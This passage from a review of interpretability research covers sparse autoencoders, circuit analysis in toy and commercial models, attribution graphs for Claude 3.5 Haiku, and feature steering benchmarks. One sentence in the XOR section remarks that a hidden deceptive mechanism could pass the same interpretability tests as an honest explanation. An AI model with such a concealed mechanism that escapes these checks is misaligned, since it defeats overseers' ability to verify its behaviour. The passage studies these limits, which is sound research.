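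Patrick Leask and colleagues questioned in 2025 whether latents are basic units. They trained an SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the directions in another SAE's dictionary, and found that latents in large dictionaries can be broken down further. For example, a latent for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". They also found that small dictionaries were incomplete, because larger ones contained information missing from them.

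Peng and colleagues did the decomposition in the other direction. One latent in their dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and they rewrote it as a mixture of more specific latents from a dictionary of 131,072. Both decompositions make sense to a reader, so writing one dictionary in terms of another doesn't show which of them, if either, the network uses.

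### Features that are not single directions

Some of the disagreement may arise because not all of a network's features have the form that SAEs assume. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The models use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the researchers could change the answers by intervening on it.

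An SAE can give each day its own latent and rebuild the activations well, but the seven latents would leave out that Sunday is next to Monday, which the network needs for the calculation. Continuous quantities are even harder to capture this way. If a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle and an SAE covers the circle with twelve latents, rotating all twelve by ten degrees gives an equally good dictionary, so the data give no reason to prefer one set over the other.

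Paulo and Belrose mention this as a possible reason why SAEs with different starting points disagree. If so, the unshared latents should be concentrated in features with several dimensions, which researchers could check. Engels and colleagues found the circles by looking for clusters of SAE latents, so latents can be useful even if they aren't the network's own units.

### Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

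Researchers cannot interpret millions of latents by hand, so they rely on automated scores that measure how well a written description predicts activations. Cammarata's 2023 project scored neurons in this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found such scores useful but warned early on that they may introduce systematic biases.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, latents from the trained and random networks got similar automated interpretability scores. A control in which every token had a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance.

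A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a latent that is active only on the word "file". Such a latent is easy to describe and gets a high score. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They also found many latents for single words, but few others that made sense. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent, and found that latents in trained networks respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in random networks remain tied to one or a few. Trained networks therefore contain more for an SAE to find, but a high average score does not show that the SAE has found it.

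Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the same number of latents as there were features. When some features were common and others rare, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

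These data were unusually crowded, since 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere with each other more than 160 active latents in 2,304, a typical setting in the experiments on a real model. But when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another design recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67 percent of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has recovered the true features.

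In experiments on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions that had to keep some of their random starting values. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing its language, it scored 0.73, against 0.72 for normal SAEs.

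This baseline is less random than it sounds, because its latents can still learn a great deal. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until their similarity is 0.6 and stay within the limit. Stricter versions did worse. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was about 0.6, and the share of variance reconstructed fell from 85 to 58 percent. With the encoder fixed instead, only about 30 percent of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Learning the directions therefore matters, but standard scores barely distinguish a good dictionary from a partly random one.

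The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests something closer to the network's own units. A method must find where a model stores a task variable, and researchers check the answer by swapping that part of the model's activations between two inputs and seeing whether the output changes as it should. SAE latents did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vectors. This counts against SAEs, especially in the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect single coordinates to mean anything. A method that learned directions from labelled examples did best, so the variables may have directions that SAEs fail to isolate.

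### Three new designs

Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs (2025) to reduce splitting and absorption. The dictionary consists of nested parts, and each part must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. In the snake example, suppose the inner part contains only the "starts with s" latent. If that latent doesn't activate on "snake", the inner part's squared error is 2 instead of 1. Absorption still reduces the penalty by 0.59λ but now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

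Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption, as intended. They were also better at isolating concepts in a few latents and at erasing a chosen concept from a model, but slightly worse at reconstruction. Those two gains count as modest new successes because they were not part of the definition of absorption, though anyone who thought absorption harmful would have expected them. On the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features. But those features were independent of one another, so the test included no pairs of broad and narrow features, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to handle.

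Another defect of SAEs is that they describe the activations at one point in a network but not how a layer produces them. Transcoders, which Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues studied in 2024, address this by using sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers can then trace which latents in one layer influence those in the next and make new predictions about the effect of removing a latent. Successful predictions support the transcoder's description of the computation, but they don't imply that only one dictionary could have given that description.

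Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in the same year. Separate SAEs count a feature again in every layer where it persists, whereas a crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers together. Crosscoders were built to remove this repetition, but they can also learn one dictionary for two models. This led to a new prediction that some latents belong only to the model that has had extra training, and so reveal what the training added. The first version of this prediction was partly wrong. In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues compared a chat model with the model it came from, and found that many latents that seemed unique to the chat model were artifacts of the sparsity penalty. A different sparsity rule removed much of the problem.

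### Atomic features

The most ambitious defence of the original conjecture changes the theory instead of the SAE. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K "atomic" features, with K much smaller than the number of dimensions. They prove that if the features occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer active features per input. A smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many active features.

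They then prove that an SAE too small for all the atoms will still recover the most common ones, as long as its sparsity suits the data. Similarly, someone with a very limited vocabulary does better to keep ordinary words like "tree" than to invent a word for "tree beside a pavement", which would make it hard to describe a tree in a field. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary of 10,000 latents is certain to recover only some multiple of 100 atoms, although simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

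The theory explains why SAEs can disagree about rare features and still agree about common ones. Unlike the 2023 conjecture, it can also be proved wrong, because it requires the common latents in a small dictionary to reappear in every larger one. In the two embedding models, 73 and 69 percent of the directions in a 4,096-direction dictionary had matches in all five larger dictionaries. More common latents were more likely to reappear.

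The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features common to both. Across pairs of datasets, between 26 and 59 percent of SAE directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, at most 15 percent matched, and usually close to zero. A fair comparison needs SAEs with different random starting values, because SAEs that start with the same values can remain similar after training. Paulo and Belrose point out that this may have inflated the agreement between layers reported in an earlier study, whose SAEs all had the same starting values.

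A third prediction was that broad latents lost through splitting or absorption would return in large enough dictionaries. The latent for "a" did return, and on average SAEs recovered both broad and narrow features best at the two largest sizes, 65,536 and 131,072. But Peng and colleagues had also allowed more active latents in larger dictionaries, with 32 in the smallest, 64 in the middle ones and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the small dictionaries as well, recovery no longer dipped and then rose with dictionary size. Absorbing a broad feature saves an active latent, which is unnecessary when the limit is high enough. This suggests that the number of active latents, more than the size of the dictionary, brought the lost latent back.

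By Lakatos's standard, this is the best repair of the conjecture so far, because its risky predictions about persistence largely succeeded. It shows that part of a dictionary is stable, but a stable latent could still reflect common topics in the text instead of units that the network relies on. Repeating the experiment on an embedding model with random weights would show how much of the stability comes from training. The small dictionary also has only 4,096 latents, 3 percent of the number in the largest one, so their persistence is little evidence about the rest.

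The theory is also compatible with the falling overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, provided the number of shared latents keeps rising as dictionaries grow. The shared fraction may still shrink because larger dictionaries add more rare features. The latents that persist across dictionary sizes should also be the ones that persist across random starting points. If they are different latents, neither kind of stability is a good guide to what the network itself represents.

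## Circuits: whether a known mechanism predicts behaviour

A dictionary describes what a network represents, and a circuit is a claim about how the network computes with those representations. Researchers can test such a claim by intervening on the computation, which is why *Zoom In* asked whether someone who understands a circuit can predict the effect of an edit. Olah and colleagues ran a strict version of this test on the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. Circuits in language models are rarely simple enough to build by hand, so researchers usually change activations instead of weights.

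### Ablation and patching on one sentence

A good language model should continue the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Suppose a much simplified model has three components, A, B and C, and each adds a number to a score for how much more likely the model is to output a number above 73 than a lower one. On this sentence they add 3, 1 and 1, so the score is 5.

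Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many inputs. Setting A to zero lowers the score from 5 to 2. Activation patching instead gives the component the output it would have had on a different input. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, change 1973 to 1901, which keeps the form of the sentence but removes the reason to avoid numbers below 73. The procedure has three steps:

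1. Run the model on the 1901 sentence and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the 1973 sentence, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the new score with the original 5.

| Component | Output for 1973 | Output for 1901 | Score with this component at zero | Score with this component patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

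Ablation suggests that B matters, but patching shows that B adds the same amount for every year. So B may support the behaviour in general, but it carries no information about 1973.

The same method can test a whole circuit. If the proposed circuit is A and C, researchers patch everything outside it, which here is only B, and the score stays at 5. Patching A and C instead lowers the score to 0. Real components use one another's outputs as inputs, so their effects don't simply add up, and one component may compensate for the loss of another.

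Predicting that an ablation will hurt performance is not very risky, because damage to any of many parts of a network would do that. It is riskier to predict which new answer the model will give, or that an odd change will improve performance.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models is made of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a text has already mentioned the Dursleys, a name that the model splits into "D", "urs" and "leys". One head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "leys" carries a record of "urs". When "urs" appears again, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the token with that record and makes "leys" more likely to come next. The circuit works for any repeated sequence, even one of random tokens.

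Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the abrupt rise.

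Something else could have caused both changes. For example, models might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would help with many things besides induction. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. An attention head finds a token by matching against a vector called its key, and they let each head mix a token's key with that of the token before it:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

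Here s is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change a single layer is enough for induction, so the hypothesis predicted that one-layer models would now show the jump and that deeper models might show it earlier. Both happened. The prediction was risky because one-layer models have no layers to combine and the rival explanation gave no reason to expect a jump. Its main weakness is that Olsson and colleagues published it together with the result.

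"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports experiments that ablated induction heads in small models. In the small models made only of attention layers, ablating these heads removed almost all in-context learning. The paper reports no ablations for its largest models and describes the evidence there as correlational.

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean something else: a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A prompt might list ten countries with their capitals and then name an eleventh country. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads whose outputs encode the task. It also reports that some of the heads with large effects in GPT-J did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

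In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the importance of both kinds of head by ablating them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, patched the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and checked whether the correct answer became more likely.

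When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as little accuracy on tasks learned from examples as they did when random heads were ablated. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size. Induction heads had seemed to matter more in ablations without this control, but heads with high induction scores also tend to have high function-vector scores, so those ablations removed some function-vector heads too.

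On the measure used in 2022, by contrast, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The 2022 hypothesis is wrong about learning from examples in these larger models, but Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning differently. It remains open whether induction heads account for most in-context learning by their definition, because mattering more than function-vector heads doesn't show that they do.

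Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They made this revision after seeing the data, but it implies that removing induction heads during training should make function-vector heads form late or poorly. Yin and Steinhardt suggest this experiment but did not run it.

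### Three explanations of the same networks

Small networks trained on mathematical tasks should be the easiest case, because researchers can check every possible input. One such task uses the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. The network receives two of them, a and b, and must output the single permutation c that has the same effect as applying both. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a group.

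Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks do this with matrices. A representation, ρ, assigns each permutation a matrix so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. On this account the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

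The evidence looked strong. In the main network, scores of this form from just two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced neuron activations with the matrix entries the theory predicted, the loss fell by 70 percent.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same set-up but found that nearly all neurons sorted permutations into classes called cosets, such as all the permutations that send item 1 to position 5. Enough answers to questions like "is item 1 in position 5?" identify the permutation. The paper found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

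The simplest example concerns even and odd permutations, which take an even or odd number of swaps. A neuron adds +1 if the left permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, and does the opposite for the right one. If both are even or both are odd, the result is even and the total is 0. If they differ, the result is odd and the total is 2 or −2. ReLU turns −2 into 0, so the neuron outputs 0 for half of the odd results, and the network needs another neuron to detect them.

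This led to the prediction that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should let each neuron detect both cases and improve the network, even though it never trained with that function. Across 128 runs, the replacement reduced average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gave no reason to expect this improvement. Stander and colleagues' prediction had passed an unusually hard test by the standard of *Zoom In*.

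Yet in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the effects were in the same direction. A successful prediction was therefore weaker evidence for the coset explanation than it seemed, because a network that worked differently could produce the same result.

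Wu and colleagues used a different test, in which an explanation has to help prove how accurate a network is. They took the idea from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which tried it on a small transformer that picks the largest of several numbers. Running one of Wu and colleagues' networks on all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, so a good explanation should make a proof possible with less computation.

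The proof begins with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose this network always scores the right answer at least 5 higher than any other answer. If the proof shows that the differences between the real and idealised networks can reduce this lead by at most 3 on a given input, the real network must be right on that input. The share of inputs that pass this check is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

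Wu and colleagues found additional structure in how the neurons fit together and built a third explanation on it. Proofs based on this explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of 100 networks, and took about a third as long as checking every input. They guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100. This shows that the coset explanation was less complete than it had appeared, but not that it is false, because a proof can fail if its assumptions about unexplained details are too pessimistic.

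The new explanation's failures were also informative, because many of the networks without a guarantee differed from it in ways that Wu and colleagues could identify, such as missing some of the required neurons. An ordinary ablation might not have revealed these differences.

The third explanation also accounts for which representations networks learn most often, which neither earlier explanation did. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but the networks often learned larger ones. They also learned one representation with four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. In the third explanation, the smallest complete circuit for the more common one needs 25 neurons, while the other needs 100. The size of the smallest set of vectors a circuit needs determines these counts, and ranking all the representations by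 that size gives the order of frequency that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. The frequencies were already public, so this was not strictly a new prediction, but the explanation came from the structure of the weights.

### Clocks, pizzas and universality

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random starting weights learned different representations, and different numbers of them. They took their results as evidence for a weak form of universality, in which networks learn circuits from a shared family, but against a strong form, in which they learn the same circuits.

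Modular addition is a simpler task that further tests universality. Its numbers wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found a network that places numbers on circles and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can use the circles differently. They called the original method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

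The Pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, such as 10 and 3 or 9 and 4, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

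The two methods should therefore produce different outputs. The Clock's score for the right answer doesn't depend on how far apart the inputs a and b are, but the Pizza's is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, so it is zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention and compared the outputs with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent. A similar network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock. Gradual changes to the strength of attention or the width of the network could switch the method abruptly.

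Later work has challenged the idea that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. The networks similarly combine several coarse clues, each from a wave of a different frequency, even when the modulus is prime. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that the Clock and Pizza networks use geometrically equivalent representations.

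McCracken and colleagues' account of universality predicts how many frequencies a network needs, so it does more than describe networks so abstractly that they all look alike. In networks with learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer, the number should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. They trained networks with moduli of very different sizes and found this pattern. The general use of circles also seems robust, since *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found it. However, Zhong and colleagues also found some networks with other shapes.

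How universal the mechanism is depends on what someone wants to predict. The shared algorithm predicts the number of frequencies. But predicting which sums will fail after an edit that leaves only one circle requires knowing whether the network's outputs follow the Clock or the Pizza formula.

### Formal tests of published circuits

Nobody can check every input to a language model, and a circuit is usually one researcher's account of a behaviour the model has already shown. Shi and colleagues tried to standardise how researchers judge such accounts. Of the six published circuits they tested, two were synthetic, with a known program written into a transformer's weights. The other four came from trained models and covered induction, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, completing a program's documentation, and the task with years described above.

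A circuit passes their strict tests if it does the task as well as the full model, if removing it leaves nothing related to the model's performance, and if it contains no unnecessary connections. To check for unnecessary connections, they added random paths to the circuit and compared the effect of removing an original connection with that of removing an added one.

| Circuit | As good as the model | Removal leaves nothing relevant | No unnecessary connections |
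|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Program documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The success of the synthetic circuits shows that correct circuits can pass the tests. However, a circuit that is only slightly worse than the full model will fail if it is always worse, because the comparison counts how often each does better, not by how much. Shi and colleagues add that the four circuits are far from random parts of the model. A circuit passes unless the data show a fault, so a faulty one may pass if the experiment is small. The results suggest that the four circuits were useful approximations but often incomplete or larger than necessary. In two of them, removing a fifth of the connections made little difference.

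A more basic problem is that several circuits may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list all its possible circuits, and 85 of these reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, all consistent with the activations. When the researchers instead started with proposed algorithms and looked for matches in the network, two different algorithms passed every intervention. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons wide.

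One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique if they help people predict and control a network. That is reasonable for an engineer fixing one known fault, but less reassuring for someone trying to show that a model has no deceptive mechanism, because an explanation that includes such a mechanism might pass the same tests as one that doesn't.

Another reply is that XOR is too easy. It has only four inputs, apart from random noise, so many different explanations can fit it. Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though this levelled off after four tasks. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. This result makes it less likely that the problem is confined to XOR, but it doesn't show how serious the problem is in a language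 model.

Many explanations may be almost equally simple, so choosing the simplest doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. The proofs of Wu and colleagues come close to this, because they have to bound the effect of every unexplained difference. Researchers can also look for interventions where the remaining explanations predict different results, as Stander and colleagues did with the absolute value.

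### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers applying circuit analysis to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Willison, 2025). One introduced attribution graphs, which trace the steps between a prompt and the model's response, and the other used them to study a range of behaviours.

Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues began with a transcoder that had 30 million latents, each able to contribute to several later layers. For a given prompt, they replaced the model's layers of neurons with the transcoder, added corrections for its errors so that the output stayed the same, and kept the attention weights fixed. Each latent's input is then the sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and corrections. If a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "Texas" latent is 0.5, it adds 1 to the "Texas" latent's input.

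These contributions appear as arrows in the graph. The researchers removed the weak arrows and grouped similar latents by hand. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, since the transcoder might compute the same answer in a different way. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't show why a head drew on one token instead of another.

In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in the original model and activated those for California. The model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than an ablation that only stops the model from saying "Austin", because the hypothesis predicted a specific new answer. However, other researchers had already reported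 signs of two-step recall in language models, so the mechanism itself was not a surprise.

The result on rhyme was more surprising, because the researchers had expected to show that the model chose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The model was given a first line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated "green" instead, it wrote a different line ending in "green". In 25 poems tested this way, the line ended in the inserted word about 70 percent of the time. A model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment might have written "green" early or not at all, but it would not be expected to write a sentence that led up to the word.

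These examples show what the method can do when it works, but they don't show how often that happens. The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come mainly from that quarter. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, so the figure is not a success rate for predictions made in advance.

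Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared across languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and treats this as evidence of a "conceptual universality". This differs from the universality in *Zoom In*, which is across separately trained networks, because the languages here share one set of weights. Separate networks might each connect French and English in their own way.

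Open-source tools released in May 2025 let outsiders draw similar graphs for other models. Researchers used them on Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, and found two-step reasoning like that in the Dallas example. The rhyme result replicated less well. Jatin Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the same kind of poem and found that it improvised, without choosing its final word in advance. Michael Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that they often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned the line around it. On simpler tasks, such as choosing between "a" and "an" before a noun, planning increased with model size. This fits the idea that planning develops as models grow, which would explain why Haiku plans its rhymes and Gemma 2 2B does not. If so, larger open models should plan whole lines of verse, and outsiders can test that prediction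 without access to Haiku.

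## Steering: whether amplifying a feature changes behaviour as expected

Steering means turning latents up or down to change a model's behaviour. Researchers used it in Anthropic's rhyme experiments to test an account of a circuit, and they can also use it to test the label of a single latent. The weak form of the prediction is that if a latent corresponds to a feature the model uses, raising the latent's activation should change the output in the way the label implies. The strong form is that steering with latents changes behaviour more precisely than other methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and directions computed from labelled examples. The strong form is the better test of SAEs, because a method that finds the network's own units should have an advantage over one that does not.

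### Adding a direction

To steer with an SAE, researchers add a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation vector x at one layer, usually on every token:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is the latent's direction and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the latent. In a variant called clamping, researchers choose the activation a that the latent should end up with:

x′ = x + (a − f)d

where f is the latent's activation before the change. If a is 10, clamping adds 8d on a token where the latent was at 2, and 10d where it was inactive.

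If the output changes as expected, the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour, but it need not be one of the network's real features. Suppose a real feature has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with d. Adding 10d raises the reading along that feature by 8, so the model may behave much as if the researchers had amplified the feature itself. Korznikov and colleagues found that fixed random directions scored fairly well on editing, and concluded that success at such edits cannot distinguish learned directions from random ones.

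Very high activations are also limited as evidence because they show how a model responds to a signal it would never normally produce. Suppressing a latent on text where it is already active comes closer to testing what the unedited model does.

### Golden Gate Claude

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

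In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to this version of the model for 24 hours. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that the model would suggest spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and that when asked for a love story, it would write about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

This was a clear success for the weak prediction, but it was one vivid example out of millions of latents. Anthropic described the edit as "a precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with prompting and fine-tuning. The edit did change activations along only a single direction, but its effect on behaviour was imprecise, because the model brought up the bridge in reply to most queries, relevant or not. The announcement included no measurements comparing the edited model with one simply instructed to keep mentioning the bridge.

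The demonstration also tested the label only at extreme activations, whereas *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that the label fits less than 10 percent of the latent's normal activations. The poor fit is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm, because an alarm has to work at naturally occurring activations, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to turn the latent up as far as it will go.

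### Social bias and side effects

That October, Esin Durmus and colleagues published a more systematic study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They chose 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views and varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. At each strength, the model answered multiple-choice questions that measured its biases, political choices, and general and medical knowledge.

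All 29 latents had about the same usable range, from −5 to 5, which surprised the researchers. Outside that range, the model's accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

Within the range, turning up many latents had the effect their labels implied. Turning up "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percent, and turning up "left-wing political ideologies" reduced them by 47 percent. But the pro-life latent also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22 percent, and it did not appear to be active on texts about immigration. An immigration latent changed those answers by only about 4 percent.

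A label that names only a topic doesn't imply which way steering will move a score, so even the weak prediction can't be tested until someone specifies a direction. For example, turning up the latent for "gender bias awareness" increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. Durmus and colleagues suggested that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers. But a fall in the gender score would have fit the label equally well, since a model that is more aware of bias might avoid it.

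Steering with a latent for "multiple perspectives and balance" gave the most encouraging result. At a strength of 5, it reduced the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age bias score by 17 percent, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. A preliminary comparison with prompting, on abortion and immigration, was less encouraging for the strong prediction, because prompts affected the intended topic about as much as steering did and had about as many side effects.

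The study covered only 29 latents, and its estimates were noisy because the model answered each question just ten times. The researchers also steered the model while it read each question, which may have changed how it understood the question. However, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a separate study from about the same time, also reports that steering reduced performance.

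### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, the first large comparison of ways to make a model bring a given concept into its answers. They tested a dozen methods on two instruction-following models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and steered each at two layers. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the automatically written labels of SAE latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained by Google DeepMind.

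For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength on five of them and scored the method on the other five. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

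An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat the concept over and over or by leaving its answers unchanged.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
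| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent's direction | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Uses the probe's direction | 0.098 |

SAE steering's loss to prompting matters to anyone who wants a practical tool, but it is weak evidence about the theory behind SAEs, because developers had trained these models to follow instructions. The difference vector is a better test of the theory because, like SAE steering, it adds one direction to the activations. It is also crude, since it picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of texts, so a direction that matched the network's own feature should have beaten it. Instead, the difference vector had the higher average score and won about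 59 percent of the comparisons with SAEs.

The difference vector had the advantage of labelled data, because Wu and colleagues generated 144 training examples per concept for the methods that needed them. The automatic labels also put SAEs at a disadvantage, since many described single words and missed broader ideas. If a label was wrong, the other methods still learned the concept it named, while the SAE used a latent that did something else. Wu and colleagues accepted that poor labels explained at least part of the result, and suggested testing whether better ones would raise the scores. The design did favour SAEs in one respect, because every concept on the list was supposed to have its own latent.

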